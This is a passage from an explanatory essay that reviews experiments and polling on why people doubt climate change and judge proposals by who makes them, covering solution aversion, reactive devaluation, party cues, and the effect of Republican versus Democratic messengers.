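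None of these experiments tested whether the label changed anyone's belief in global warming. They mainly measured which product people would choose in a hypothetical situation and whether they thought the charge should be compulsory. A Republican who refuses a "tax" and accepts an "offset" may believe the same things about the climate both times. The table is therefore useful for deciding what to call a carbon charge to win public support, but of little use for convincing people that the planet is warming.

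### Twenty dollars for the climate

Lasse Stoetzer and Florian Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, tested whether people play down climate change to excuse their own selfish behaviour. They measured belief but varied something other than the remedy. They published the study as a registered report, which *Nature Climate Change* accepted before they collected any data, so the journal could not reject it for having a dull result.

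They recruited 4,000 American adults who broadly matched the population in age, sex, income, region and education, and divided them into five groups of about 800. In one group, each participant could let $20 go to a climate charity or keep the money. In a comparison group, each participant could only divide $20 between two climate charities. Both groups then had to guess, without warning, how many in every hundred climate scientists were unconvinced that people are mainly responsible for recent warming. Participants could earn up to $4 for an accurate guess.

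About 41 per cent of those who could take the money did so. If people deny climate change to feel better about harming the climate, this group should have guessed that more scientists had doubts than the comparison group did. It guessed slightly fewer, 33.3 on average against 35.6. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 fewer doubters to 0.8 more. The results are therefore consistent with at most a tiny average effect in the predicted direction.

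Two other tests also found no clear effect. In one, participants chose between a video that followed the science and one that disputed it. The sceptical video was picked by 49.7 per cent of those who could take the $20 and 51.5 per cent of those who could not. In the other, Stoetzer and Zimmermann told a further group about the videos before the money decision, to see whether the prospect of an excuse encouraged selfishness. In that group 44 per cent took the money, compared with 41 per cent of those not told in advance, a gap that chance could easily explain.

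The questions seem to have worked, since Republicans in the comparison group guessed 13 more doubting scientists than Democrats did, and 60 per cent of Republicans chose the sceptical video against 39 per cent of Democrats. A weak motive more plausibly explains the null result. Only one participant in ten received any extra payment, and in the groups that guessed about scientists a coin toss decided whether it came from the donation choice or the guess. The chance to keep $20 was therefore worth about a dollar on average. Few people need to change their view of climate science to feel comfortable keeping so little, though four in ten did want the money.

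Stoetzer and Zimmermann offered two interpretations. Motivated reasoning may play a negligible role in beliefs about climate change, perhaps because many people see nothing shameful in harming the climate and so need no excuse for it. Or people may deny climate change mainly out of loyalty to a political group, which the $20 did not affect.

This study tested a broader claim than solution aversion. Participants did not read about a carbon tax or a new regulation, and both groups read about the same charities. The null result counts against the idea that any uncomfortable motive will produce climate denial, and therefore against extending solution aversion to everyone who flies or drives a big car. It neither supports nor weakens Campbell and Kay's narrower claim about disliked policies, and it does not directly show which remedy to present first.

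However, the design's payments for accuracy would be worth borrowing, because they give participants a reason to report what they really think rather than register a protest. Campbell and Kay did not pay for accuracy, and repeating Study 2 with such payments would help to show whether Republicans' beliefs had changed or only their answers.

### Loyalty, purity and bald eagles

People who advise leading with an agreeable remedy often also advise appealing to the audience's values. Much of this advice draws on moral foundations theory, in which liberals judge moral questions mostly by harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists call the last three binding morals because they hold groups together.

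Wolsko and colleagues applied the theory to the environment in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (2016). They rewrote environmental appeals around patriotism, authority and purity, and added pictures of flags and bald eagles. OSU-Cascades' *Framing discourse around conservative values shifts climate change attitudes* reported that conservatives became more favourable to environmental concerns, while liberals hardly changed.

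Later attempts to reproduce the effect have mostly failed. In *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) ran a preregistered replication with two studies. In both, appeals to conservative values did not bridge the divide between liberals and conservatives in environmental attitudes or in what people said they would do. An earlier, unpublished preregistered replication by Crawford also failed.

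Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, tested the three values separately. They assigned 705 American adults to read a message about loyalty to the country, respect for authority or the purity of nature, or a plain message without these values. Participants' intentions to conserve were about 0.15 points lower on a seven-point scale for each step to the right in their politics. None of the three messages about values significantly weakened this relationship or significantly increased conservatives' interest in receiving more information.

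The sample leaned left, with only about 215 conservatives among the 705 participants, or about 54 for each message. The plain message also mentioned protecting "the places we live in", which may have appealed a little to local loyalty. Kim and colleagues also cite contrary evidence. In a 2013 experiment by Feinberg and Willer, a message about purity raised conservatives' belief in global warming, and a Turkish study later reproduced its effect on environmental attitudes.

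The messages in Kim's study all ended with the same remedies: recycling, consuming less, using efficient appliances and driving less. A conservative who dislikes being told to drive less would dislike it just as much after a paragraph about loyalty, so solution aversion would lead one to expect these messages to fail. But their failure weakens the broader hope that a speaker can make an unpopular remedy acceptable by changing the language around it.

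### Sandbags or carbon cuts

Responses to climate change fall into mitigation (reducing the emissions that cause warming) and adaptation (preparing for its effects). Adaptation seems likely to appeal to conservatives, since it can involve self-reliance and preparation for danger. Republican governors in Florida and Texas have funded it without saying much about the cause of warming.

In *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*, a Northwestern University working paper, Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025) tested how Republicans respond to adaptation. They preregistered their hypotheses and surveyed 1,516 Republicans in December 2024. Everyone answered questions about adaptation measures, such as stricter building codes and tax credits for flood pumps. Half saw questions that mentioned only extreme weather, while the other half saw questions that attributed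 the extreme weather to human-induced climate change. Everyone then answered the same questions about mitigation, including whether climate change was happening and whether humans were causing it.

Republicans supported adaptation policies somewhat more than mitigation policies (averages of 4.41 and 4.18 on a seven-point scale). Support for adaptation was higher when the questions didn't mention climate change (4.59 versus 4.23), and this difference came mostly from Republicans who identified strongly with the party. But people said they were less likely to take adaptive steps themselves, such as buying sandbags, than steps such as buying energy-efficient light bulbs. Bayes and colleagues suggest that people may see sandbags as an expense and the light bulbs as a way to save money.

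The most useful result for solution aversion is the average score for belief in climate change and the importance of reducing it. It was 4.22 among people who had just answered questions about adapting to extreme weather and 4.23 among those whose questions had given climate change as the cause. The first group, half the sample, had spent several minutes on a fairly appealing remedy, described without the words that might put them off, and were no more willing to believe in the problem.

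This is only an indirect test, because both groups considered the same remedies. A direct test would compare people who had read about adaptation with people who had read about carbon taxes. It would also avoid a problem with the questions that mentioned climate change, which asked about harms "due to human-induced climate change". A Republican who thinks storms are getting worse for natural reasons has to give such a question a lower rating, whatever he thinks about sea walls.

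The practical lesson for a governor who wants money for sea walls is to talk about storms. This approach neither reduced nor raised support for cutting emissions.

### How many experiments failed quietly

The published literature contains only a selection of the experiments that researchers ran. *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments*, by Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues, covers 121 experiments published between 2007 and June 2020, a period that includes the original solution aversion studies and Dixon's free-market messages. None of the studies was preregistered, and about 92 per cent reported a statistically significant main effect, a higher success rate than any field achieves by testing uncertain ideas.

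The team also surveyed the experimenters. Of the 63 who replied, 50 had found non-significant effects. Of those, 38 had tried to publish them and 24 had succeeded, usually by including them in a paper with significant results.

Claims that a message works on Republicans or conservatives in particular are also vulnerable to omitted interaction bias. Suppose a free-market message persuades older people more than younger ones, and the Republicans in a sample are older than the Democrats. Researchers who look only at party will attribute the effect to Republicans' politics. Fesenfeld and colleagues re-analysed ten published studies of party differences with a method that allows for such overlaps, and found that the differences were often not robust. Dixon's finding about conservatives and Campbell and Kay's finding about Republicans are claims of this kind, so a new preregistered experiment with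 several hundred conservatives reading each message would be more informative than another small one.

Campaigners have started to lower their expectations. The Climate Advocacy Lab, which advises them on research, still lists free-market policies among the approaches that may suit conservatives best, but it warns that the average climate message changes the minds of only about one in 43 people who see it. By comparison, the gap in agreement with the science in Campbell and Kay's Study 2 was equivalent to about one Republican in three.

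## Judging a proposal by who makes it

The climate experiments mostly varied the remedy rather than the person proposing it. Social psychologists and political scientists have a longer tradition of experiments that keep a proposal's wording the same and credit it to different people.

Most of this research measures support for a remedy. Its methods could detect Martin voting against cameras he wants because Councillor Vickers proposed them, but not Martin doubting the burglary figures for the same reason. An effect on his vote makes an effect on his belief more plausible but doesn't prove it.

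### Offers from an adversary

In 1988, the Stanford psychologist Lee Ross and his colleague Constance Stillinger proposed the idea of reactive devaluation, the tendency to value an offer less because an adversary made it. In an early experiment, Stillinger and others asked American pedestrians about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to make drastic cuts in their nuclear weapons. When the pedestrians thought that President Ronald Reagan had proposed it, 90 per cent said the plan was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was 80 per cent when they thought it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44 per cent when they thought it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

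If the analysts serve as a rough baseline, Reagan's name added 10 points and Gorbachev's took away 36. But the pedestrians were judging who would gain from the plan, and the name attached to it is some evidence about that. Few people can work out from a short description which side would give up more, and a Soviet leader was unlikely to offer terms that hurt the Soviet Union. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, calls this kind of inference "not necessarily irrational" when people are unsure what a proposal is worth. Ross (1995) had already made a similar point in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*. The inference goes wrong when people assume that whatever helps an opponent must hurt them, since both countries could gain from having fewer missiles pointed at them.

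A second study used a dispute at Stanford over whether the university should sell its South African assets because of apartheid. Students rated possible plans before and after the university announced its own. They rated the plans, including the one the university eventually chose, higher while they were still hypothetical.

The change in students' ratings is weaker evidence about proponents than the arms-control study, because students may have heard new arguments between the two ratings. They may also have liked the plan less simply because it was now on offer, whoever had offered it. *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, an Association for Psychological Science article about Ross's work, describes reactive devaluation in terms of this second effect, saying that someone who receives one concession wants a different one.

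In *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal* (2002), Maoz, Ward and colleagues changed only the stated author of a real peace plan. In their first study, Israeli Jews read a plan that Israelis had written. They rated it less favourably when they thought it was Palestinian than when they thought it came from their own government. The Palestinian label misled them about whose interests the plan served, because their own side had written it.

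In the second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs thought less of a Palestinian plan when the researchers credited it to the other side. Maoz and colleagues also compared Israeli Jewish hawks, who favour a hard line in the conflict, with doves, who favour compromise. Hawks thought that a proposal attributed to Israel's government, which was dovish at the time, was relatively bad for their own people and good for the Palestinians, while doves did not. So people can also treat a proponent of their own nationality as an adversary.

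A third study looked at whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who wrote it. A phrase such as "security arrangements" might suggest joint patrols if a friend wrote it and a loophole if an enemy did. If so, two people who disagree about a plan may have different understandings of what it proposes.

### The same welfare policy from either party

Geoffrey Cohen, then a psychologist at Yale, found something similar in American party politics. For the first of four studies in *Party Over Policy* (2003), he recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong party loyalties and strong feelings about welfare. Each read what looked like a newspaper report on a proposed state welfare policy.

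Half the students read about a generous policy, which paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added full medical insurance, food stamps, job training and college tuition. The other half read about a harsh one, which paid $250 a month, offered partial medical insurance and stopped after a year and a half. Cohen made both policies more extreme than any real American programme. Each student also read either that 95 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the policy, or the reverse. The students then rated the policy from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

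| Policy and its supporters | Average rating by liberals | Average rating by conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals gave their highest rating to the harsh policy with Democratic support, and conservatives gave theirs to the generous policy with Republican support. When Cohen gave other students no party information, liberals preferred the generous policy (4.75 to 3.31) and a small group of conservatives preferred the harsh one (4.57 to 3.17). The students could therefore tell the policies apart, but they set aside their usual preferences when they learned where their party stood.

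People do not seem to follow their party out of laziness. In one study, 31 conservative students saw a generous welfare policy and a harsh one side by side, and some also read that Republicans supported the generous policy and Democrats the harsh one. Those students preferred the generous policy, though they reported reading as closely as the others and remembered about as many details. In another study, liberals who rated themselves as knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as much as liberals who did not.

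The last study suggests that party information may instead have changed how participants understood the proposal. Cohen gave 49 liberal students a report on a job-training programme for poor people, and told some of them that Democrats opposed it and Republicans supported it. The students then wrote an editorial that they believed would go to a policy institute. Of those not told the parties' positions, 76 per cent wrote in favour of the programme, while 71 per cent of those who were told wrote against it. Among the students who knew the parties' positions, 54 per cent portrayed the programme as mostly harsh, for example as pushing people into menial work, compared with 16 per cent of the others.

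This last result concerns facts as well as preferences, but the facts are about the remedy. Cohen came closest to measuring belief in the problem when he had coders score the editorials on four points, including whether they blamed poverty on the poor or on their circumstances. Students who knew that Democrats opposed the programme put more weight on the need for aid and less on personal responsibility. If their view of the problem changed at all, they took poverty more seriously. But Cohen combined the four scores into one index, so it is unclear whether their views on the causes of poverty changed.

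In every study the students denied that their party had influenced them. In the first, they rated its influence at 3.25 out of 7, against 5.71 for the details of the policy and 5.88 for their own philosophy of government. To test whether they were embarrassed to admit it, Cohen ran a follow-up in which 29 liberals sealed unsigned questionnaires in envelopes and put them in a box with other envelopes. Their ratings of the generous policy fell from 5.20 to 4.07 when they read that Democrats opposed it, but they did not report significantly more party influence than students who had read nothing about the parties.

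Students in the job-training study thought party lawmakers influenced other students more than themselves. They rated the influence at 3.43 on themselves, 5.24 on the average Democrat at their school and 5.61 on the average Republican. This makes it hard to detect proponent aversion by asking people why they doubt something. Martin would probably say, and believe, that he had simply looked at the burglary figures.

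Each average in the table comes from about nine students, all of whom Cohen chose for their strong views, so the results are less conclusive than they look. Most Americans are less partisan, and their answers would probably change less. Only a reaction against the other party is a form of proponent aversion, and Cohen pointed out that he could not separate it from the influence of the students' own party, because the students usually learned both parties' positions at once.

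### McCain, Obama and the push from the other side

Political scientist Stephen Nicholson separated reactions to a policy from reactions to its backer during the 2008 presidential campaign. Barack Obama and John McCain took the same position on immigration reform and on housing foreclosures, so he could truthfully attribute the same policy to either candidate. Some participants read only the policy, some also read that Obama supported it, and some also read that McCain did.

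Nicholson summarised the results in the American Journal of Political Science's *Polarizing Cues* (2014). Democrats were more likely to oppose a policy if McCain backed it, and Republicans were more likely to oppose one that Obama backed. Neither leader's support made members of his own party more favourable to a policy. In the original article, also called *Polarizing Cues* (2012), Nicholson reported the same pattern for President George W. Bush, whose endorsement increased opposition among Democrats but not support among Republicans. He also found that leaders' names had this effect but party names did not.

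Nicholson's result looks like Martin's reaction to Vickers, but a Democrat who reads only that McCain supports a policy may guess that Obama opposes it, and so may be following his own side. *Updating amidst Disagreement*, a later set of experiments on party cues, gives some support to this reading. Partisans who knew their own party's position, and who could answer on a continuous scale, took the other party's position into account and became more moderate. If the other party's name alone repelled people, it should still have done so when they knew their own party's position.

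Leaders probably also influence their own supporters more than they did in Nicholson's experiments. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, write that "perhaps hundreds" of survey experiments have shown that party cues affect policy opinions. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, studied two real welfare reforms in Finland and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to reforms that their own parties had started. Perhaps Nicholson's participants already had a good idea of where their candidate stood by late 2008, so naming him told them little.

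### Arguments that go against one's own leader

These results could mean that party loyalty stops people from weighing evidence once they know which side they are on. In September 2021 Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested this on 24 issues, from foreign aid to the death penalty, with more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden in 2020. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) describes the study.

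Each participant gave an opinion on five of them. Before answering, some read where their party's leader stood, some read arguments and evidence against the leader's position, some read both, and some read neither. Trump voters, for instance, might read that Trump approved of waterboarding suspected terrorists, or a paragraph citing a Senate report that such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence, or both. If loyalty makes people discount evidence against their leader's position, the paragraph should have had less effect on voters who also read Trump's view.

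In Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), learning a party leader's position moved people towards it, as in earlier research, but arguments also moved them, by a similar amount whether or not they knew what the leader thought. The pattern was the same across issues and demographic groups. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Rand and Tappin concluded that people treat a leader's position and an argument as separate pieces of evidence and combine them. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently reran the main analysis, added further checks and got the same results.

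This is much stronger evidence about ordinary voters than Cohen's, because the sample was far larger and the issues more varied. But Tappin and his colleagues varied what people knew about their own leader's position, not who delivered the argument. Their result suggests that Martin would still respond to a good police report if his favourite councillor said that burglary was flat, but it leaves open whether he would respond to the same report if Vickers handed it to him. The researchers also noted that other arguments might have worked differently, and that in real life leaders' positions come with talking points from friendly media.

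Later work by Tappin helps to explain why cues matter more in some studies than in others. One old theory is that party cues are a shortcut for people who know little about a policy or do not want to think about it. Tappin and Mckay tested both parts of this theory in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026). According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow partisan cues, but encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect. The second finding is consistent with Cohen's studies, in which careful readers still followed their party. The first is harder to reconcile with those studies, because his students had plenty of detail about the welfare policies. But his students were unusually partisan, and information can weaken the effect of a cue without eliminating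 it.

### Four reasons to resist a proponent

We can know that a name changes people's opinions without knowing why. Martin could resist Vickers for at least four reasons, which call for different responses. He may think Vickers is unreliable, or that Vickers wants something that would be bad for Martin. He may worry that agreeing would make him look like a traitor to his friends. Or he may just dislike Vickers.

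A researcher could separate these reasons by finding residents who dislike Vickers and telling a random half of them something that should remove one reason but not the others.

| Reason for resisting | What Martin might think | What a random half of residents learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vickers is unreliable | "He gets his figures wrong." | Auditors checked his past figures and found them accurate |
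| His interests are opposed to mine | "He'll make money out of this." | He has no shares in the camera company and would pay the highest levy |
| Agreeing would be disloyal | "My friends would never let me forget it." | Nobody will see their answers, whereas the other half expect the local paper to print theirs |
| I dislike him | "I can't stand the man." | He spent a weekend helping a neighbour look for a lost dog |

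If hearing about the audit raises people's belief in the burglary figures, unreliability was part of the reason for their doubt, and the same logic applies to the other rows. The tests can run together. Four pieces of information, each either present or absent, make 16 versions of the text, so 400 residents give 25 readers per version. Each comparison still uses all 400 residents, the 200 who saw a given piece of information and the 200 who did not.

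Existing studies include partial versions of some of these tests. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports one for reliability, an experiment on a technology that would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Republicans trusted a Republican messenger 1.03 points more than a Democratic one on a scale from 0 to 10, but their support for the technology was only 0.37 points higher when the messenger was Republican. For Democrats, a messenger from their own party raised trust by 1.26 points and support by 0.41. So people can trust a messenger much less while supporting the proposal only slightly less.

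Trust may matter more when the speaker is reporting a problem than when the speaker is proposing a remedy. A resident can read the terms of a camera scheme and judge them for herself, but she has to rely on someone else for the number of burglaries. So a proponent's effect on support for a remedy may not be a good guide to the proponent's effect on belief in the problem.

*The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* reports a cleaner test of the role of opposed interests. Israeli Jews read about a concession that Israel had proposed to the Palestinians, and then learned that the Palestinians had either accepted or rejected it. They viewed the concession more favorably if the Palestinians had rejected it. Israel was the proponent in both versions, so distrust or dislike of the proponent cannot explain the difference. The readers seem to have taken the Palestinians' approval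 as a sign that Israel was giving away too much.

One of Cohen's unexpected results may belong here. When Republicans were the supporters, liberal and conservative students both rated the generous policy higher than the harsh one, 4.94 to 3.70. When Democrats were the supporters, the harsh policy scored slightly higher, though that difference could easily be chance. One explanation Cohen suggested is that people trust those who argue against their own apparent bias. On that account, Vickers might be more persuasive about cameras if he had spent years campaigning against them.

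The evidence on disloyalty is mixed. Cohen's liberal participants still followed their party when they answered in sealed envelopes, which suggests that fear of other people's reactions was not the main cause. But loyalty could still matter, because someone may feel like a traitor in private. Nicholson found that leaders' names put people off and party names did not. That also fits this explanation poorly, since backing the other party's policy ought to feel disloyal whichever name is on it.

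That finding fits personal dislike better, but a leader's name brings more than dislike to mind. A Republican reading "Obama" in 2008 might have thought of his manner, his voting record or his plans for taxes. The story of the lost dog is meant to change only how residents feel about Vickers, but people may assume that a kind man is also an honest one. The researcher would have to ask residents how accurate they think his figures are and check whether the story changed their answers. She should also ask them how many burglaries there were last year before asking how they would vote on the cameras. Otherwise she will measure only support for the proposal, as nearly all earlier researchers did.

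## Doubting climate change because of who raises it

Climate change is one of the few subjects on which researchers have tested whether a messenger affects belief in the problem itself, and not only support for a remedy. They had a growing partisan divide in American opinion to explain. Republicans and Democrats barely differed in their beliefs about climate change before governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to cut emissions. In Gallup polls, the share of Democrats who worried about climate change a great deal was 14 points higher than the share of Republicans in 2000, and 49 points higher in 2017.

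Those figures come from *Unbalanced*, a Breakthrough Institute essay by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula. They blame much of the change on a reaction like Martin's to Councillor Vickers. In their view, Republicans heard about global warming mostly from Democrats, and many came to doubt it for that reason.

Martin could ignore Vickers and go on believing whatever he already believed about burglary, which is discounting. Or he could take Vickers's word as a reason to believe the opposite and end up more doubtful than if Vickers had said nothing, which is a backlash. Both are proponent aversion, because Martin would have believed the fire chief. Merkley and Stecula claim that Democrats provoked a backlash.

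### Polls, politicians and the news

The main study in *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a single measure of climate scepticism. Pollsters word their questions differently, so the share who "worry" in one poll is not comparable with the share who accept the science in another. But when a pollster repeats a question, the answers show whether opinion has moved, and researchers can combine many such movements into one trend. This gave Merkley and Stecula quarterly figures from 2001 to 2014 and yearly figures from 1986 to 2014.

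They then used software to analyse news coverage over the same years and measure possible influences on scepticism, including messages from politicians of each party. About a quarter of climate stories referred to politicians around the time of the Kyoto Protocol, and more than half did by 2014. Democrats accounted for most of the increase. At several points in the later years they appeared in more than half of all climate stories, while the share featuring Republicans declined after 2001, eventually to less than a tenth.

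Democratic politicians also sent much clearer messages than Republican politicians did. From the 1990s on, between 90 and 100 per cent of Democratic messages endorsed either the scientific consensus or the need to cut emissions. During George W. Bush's presidency, fewer than 20 per cent of Republican messages cast doubt on the science. The share rejecting either the science or the policies did not exceed 40 per cent until Barack Obama's second term.

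Republicans tended to be more sceptical about climate change when Democrats featured more in the news, and the Democratic messages seemed to come first. That order makes it less likely that Democrats were talking more about the climate in response to Republican doubt.

This is still weak evidence of causation. The quarterly series has at most 56 points and the annual series 29, and much else changed in the United States over those years, including a deep recession. The measure of Democratic messages also combined statements that warming was real with calls for the country to act on it. A Republican who became more doubtful in 2009 may have been reacting to the Democrats themselves or to the emissions limits they were trying to get through Congress. The second reaction would be solution aversion.

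Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. Republicans who learned that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science reported being more sceptical of it. This looks like a backlash against the endorsement, and random assignment rules out the recession and other events as explanations. But one experiment cannot show how much of a 35-point change over 17 years came from such backlash.

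### Al Gore's film

Merkley and Stecula's best-known example is Al Gore, the former Democratic vice-president who lost the 2000 presidential election. His climate change documentary, *An Inconvenient Truth*, came out in 2006 and helped him win a Nobel Peace Prize in 2007. In *An inconvenient truth about An Inconvenient Truth*, published in The Conversation, they reported how often he appeared in American news coverage of climate change.

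| Climate stories that featured Gore | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 48% | 57% |
| Network television (ABC, CBS and NBC) | 16% | 23% |
| High-circulation newspapers | 13% | 17% |

For comparison, James Inhofe, a Republican senator and a leading denier of climate change, appeared in none of the Fox stories in 2006 and 1 per cent of them in 2007. Around the time of the film's release, 75 per cent of Republicans told Gallup they had an unfavourable view of Gore. So the person Republican viewers saw most often in connection with global warming was someone most of them disliked.

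The Fox figures are the most striking but the hardest to interpret. A story can feature Gore because he is speaking or because a presenter is making fun of him. Merkley and Stecula found that Fox was much more likely than other outlets to carry messages disputing the consensus. A Republican who became more sceptical after watching Fox may have disliked Gore, but may also have trusted the presenter. The newspaper and network figures are easier to interpret, though fewer than a quarter of those stories featured Gore.

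Gore still comes up in arguments about climate change. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *An Inconvenient Truth at 20* called his film "a hoax in hindsight". Skeptical Science, which defends mainstream climate research, objects to ignoring the danger of rising seas "because a politician once annoyed you."

### Think tanks and industry

The best-known alternative explanation is that people who benefit from doubt spread it on purpose. In their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued that conservative think tanks, industry groups and a few contrarian scientists spent decades misleading the public, and that journalists helped them by giving both sides equal space.

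Oreskes and Conway (2022) trace this denial to conservative hostility to "Big Government", particularly the fear that regulating markets leads towards socialism. In their account, a small number of influential people disliked the remedy before they denied the problem. Some may have sincerely persuaded themselves that the problem wasn't real, which would be solution aversion, while others may have deliberately misled the public.

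Merkley and Stecula think that this campaign reached few ordinary Republicans directly. They found that between 1984 and 2014 deniers appeared in no more than 25 per cent of news articles about climate change. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16 per cent of their messages denied climate change, and most of those denials came around the time of the Kyoto Protocol. Stories that emphasised scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45 per cent of coverage in 1997 to about 10 per cent in 2014. If news coverage of organised denial had been the main cause of Republican doubt, the doubt should have eased after the late 1990s, but it grew.

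This is a good argument against the idea that false balance in mainstream news drove the change, but a weaker one against the idea that the campaign as a whole did. Merkley and Stecula accept that the campaign may have influenced Republican politicians, who could then have influenced their voters. Their analysis covered newspapers, network television and Fox News, but not talk radio, where many conservatives got their politics. McCright and colleagues also found that a message denying climate change reduced belief in it among people who encountered it.

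### Following one's own side

Republicans may also have learned their scepticism from other Republicans. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news closely were more sceptical of climate change than those who did not, but the two groups held similar views on evolution. This suggests that conservatives learned to doubt climate change, but not evolution, from political argument.

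In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, conservatives who paid close attention to politics were more likely than liberals to believe what scientists said about global warming. Tesler also compared countries and found that the United States was the only one where interest in politics predicted both scepticism among conservatives and belief among liberals.

The 1990s result is hard to explain with a simple version of solution aversion. Conservatives already disliked regulation then, so if that dislike were enough to make people doubt the science, well-informed conservatives should have been the first to doubt it. Campbell and Kay could reply that a remedy can only put people off if they think of it, and that carbon taxes were not yet familiar. That is possible, but then the explanation also depends on the politicians and journalists who publicised the remedies.

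Tesler's comparisons do not show which politicians were responsible, because a conservative who follows the news hears from both parties. His experiment points towards Republicans, since it suggested that Americans would be less sceptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, while agreement in Congress about evolution would not reduce doubts about evolution. But Merkley and Stecula think that voters both follow their own leaders and react against the other side's.

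Periods when only one party sent a clear signal should help separate the two explanations. The Bush years favour the backlash explanation, because Republican voters became more sceptical while Democratic politicians consistently endorsed the science and Republican politicians seldom attacked it. Donald Trump's first term is the opposite case, because a Republican president openly questioned global warming. *Backlash or reinforcement?* and *Elite cues and public climate attitudes* (2025) both use his presidency to test whether leaders shape public belief. If Republicans follow their leaders, they should have become more sceptical under Trump.

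Polls from that term gave conflicting results. In Monmouth University polls, the share of Republicans who believed in climate change rose from 49 per cent in 2015 to 64 per cent during Trump's presidency, according to Quartz's *Trump has been astonishingly successful at getting Republicans to believe in climate*. In Gallup polls, the share who thought human activity caused global warming fell from 40 per cent in 2017 to 35 per cent in 2018, and the share who thought scientists agreed about it fell from 53 to 42 per cent.

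The polls may conflict because they asked about different things. A Republican who had noticed more floods could become more willing to say that the climate was changing, while believing Trump that humans were not to blame. The change from 40 to 35 per cent is also small enough to be chance, since a national poll usually includes only a few hundred Republicans.

### The same correction from different people

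Experiments that change only the messenger avoid most of these problems. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs ran two on Mechanical Turk and described them in The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018). All participants read an article in which a Republican politician dismissed climate science. Some read only that, while others also read a correction from scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

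In the first experiment, a 2015 pilot, 970 people rated their beliefs from 1 to 10. The table gives the average ratings for Republicans, who made up a little over a fifth of the sample.

| Correction that Republicans read | Climate change exists | Human activity affects it |
|---|---|---|
| None (56 people) | 6.39 | 5.45 |
| From the IPCC (46 people) | 7.20 | 5.59 |
| From Democrats (49 people) | 6.51 | 5.49 |
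| From Republicans (64 people) | 7.61 | 6.23 |

Republicans who read the Democratic correction held almost the same beliefs as those who read no correction. Those who read the Republican correction rated the existence of climate change 1.2 points higher than those who read none, about half a standard deviation. They rated it only 0.4 points higher than those who read the IPCC's correction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the role of human activity, ratings were about 0.8 points higher with the Republican correction than with none, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

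The pilot used real quotations, so the corrections differed in more than their source. The Democratic correction called climate change "the most pressing issue of our time," while some of the Republicans quoted accepted only that temperatures were rising. Republican readers may have preferred the milder statements.

In their main experiment, with 1,338 people, Benegal and Scruggs tested the same correction from different messengers. Senator Inhofe called the science unsettled, and then a NASA climatologist, a Democratic senator or a Republican congressman pointed out that more than 90 per cent of scientists disagreed with him. Corrections from Republicans were generally the most persuasive for Republicans and independents. On whether climate change is a serious problem, they were up to 15 per cent more effective than corrections from scientists. Corrections from Democrats raised belief slightly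 on average, but much less than those from Republicans.

These experiments found discounting, whereas Merkley and Stecula found a backlash. The difference may arise because Benegal and Scruggs's participants had all just read a Republican politician denying the science. Republicans inclined to follow their party had therefore already heard its position, and they would have learned little from a Democrat disagreeing with a Republican senator, which they would have expected. But only about 90 Republicans, including people who leaned towards the party, read each version in the main experiment, so it could have missed a small backlash.

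Democrats were also more persuaded by a Republican's correction than by a Democrat's, which party loyalty cannot explain. A Republican who defends climate science seems to have nothing to gain and may have something to lose. Benegal and Scruggs mention Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who lost his party's 2010 primary after calling for action on climate change. Cohen suggested a similar explanation for why students of both parties preferred generous welfare that Republicans supported. If Republican messengers are persuasive because they are surprising, they would become less persuasive as more of them spoke up, though Republican voters would then have more leaders to follow.

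### Generals, scientists and party leaders

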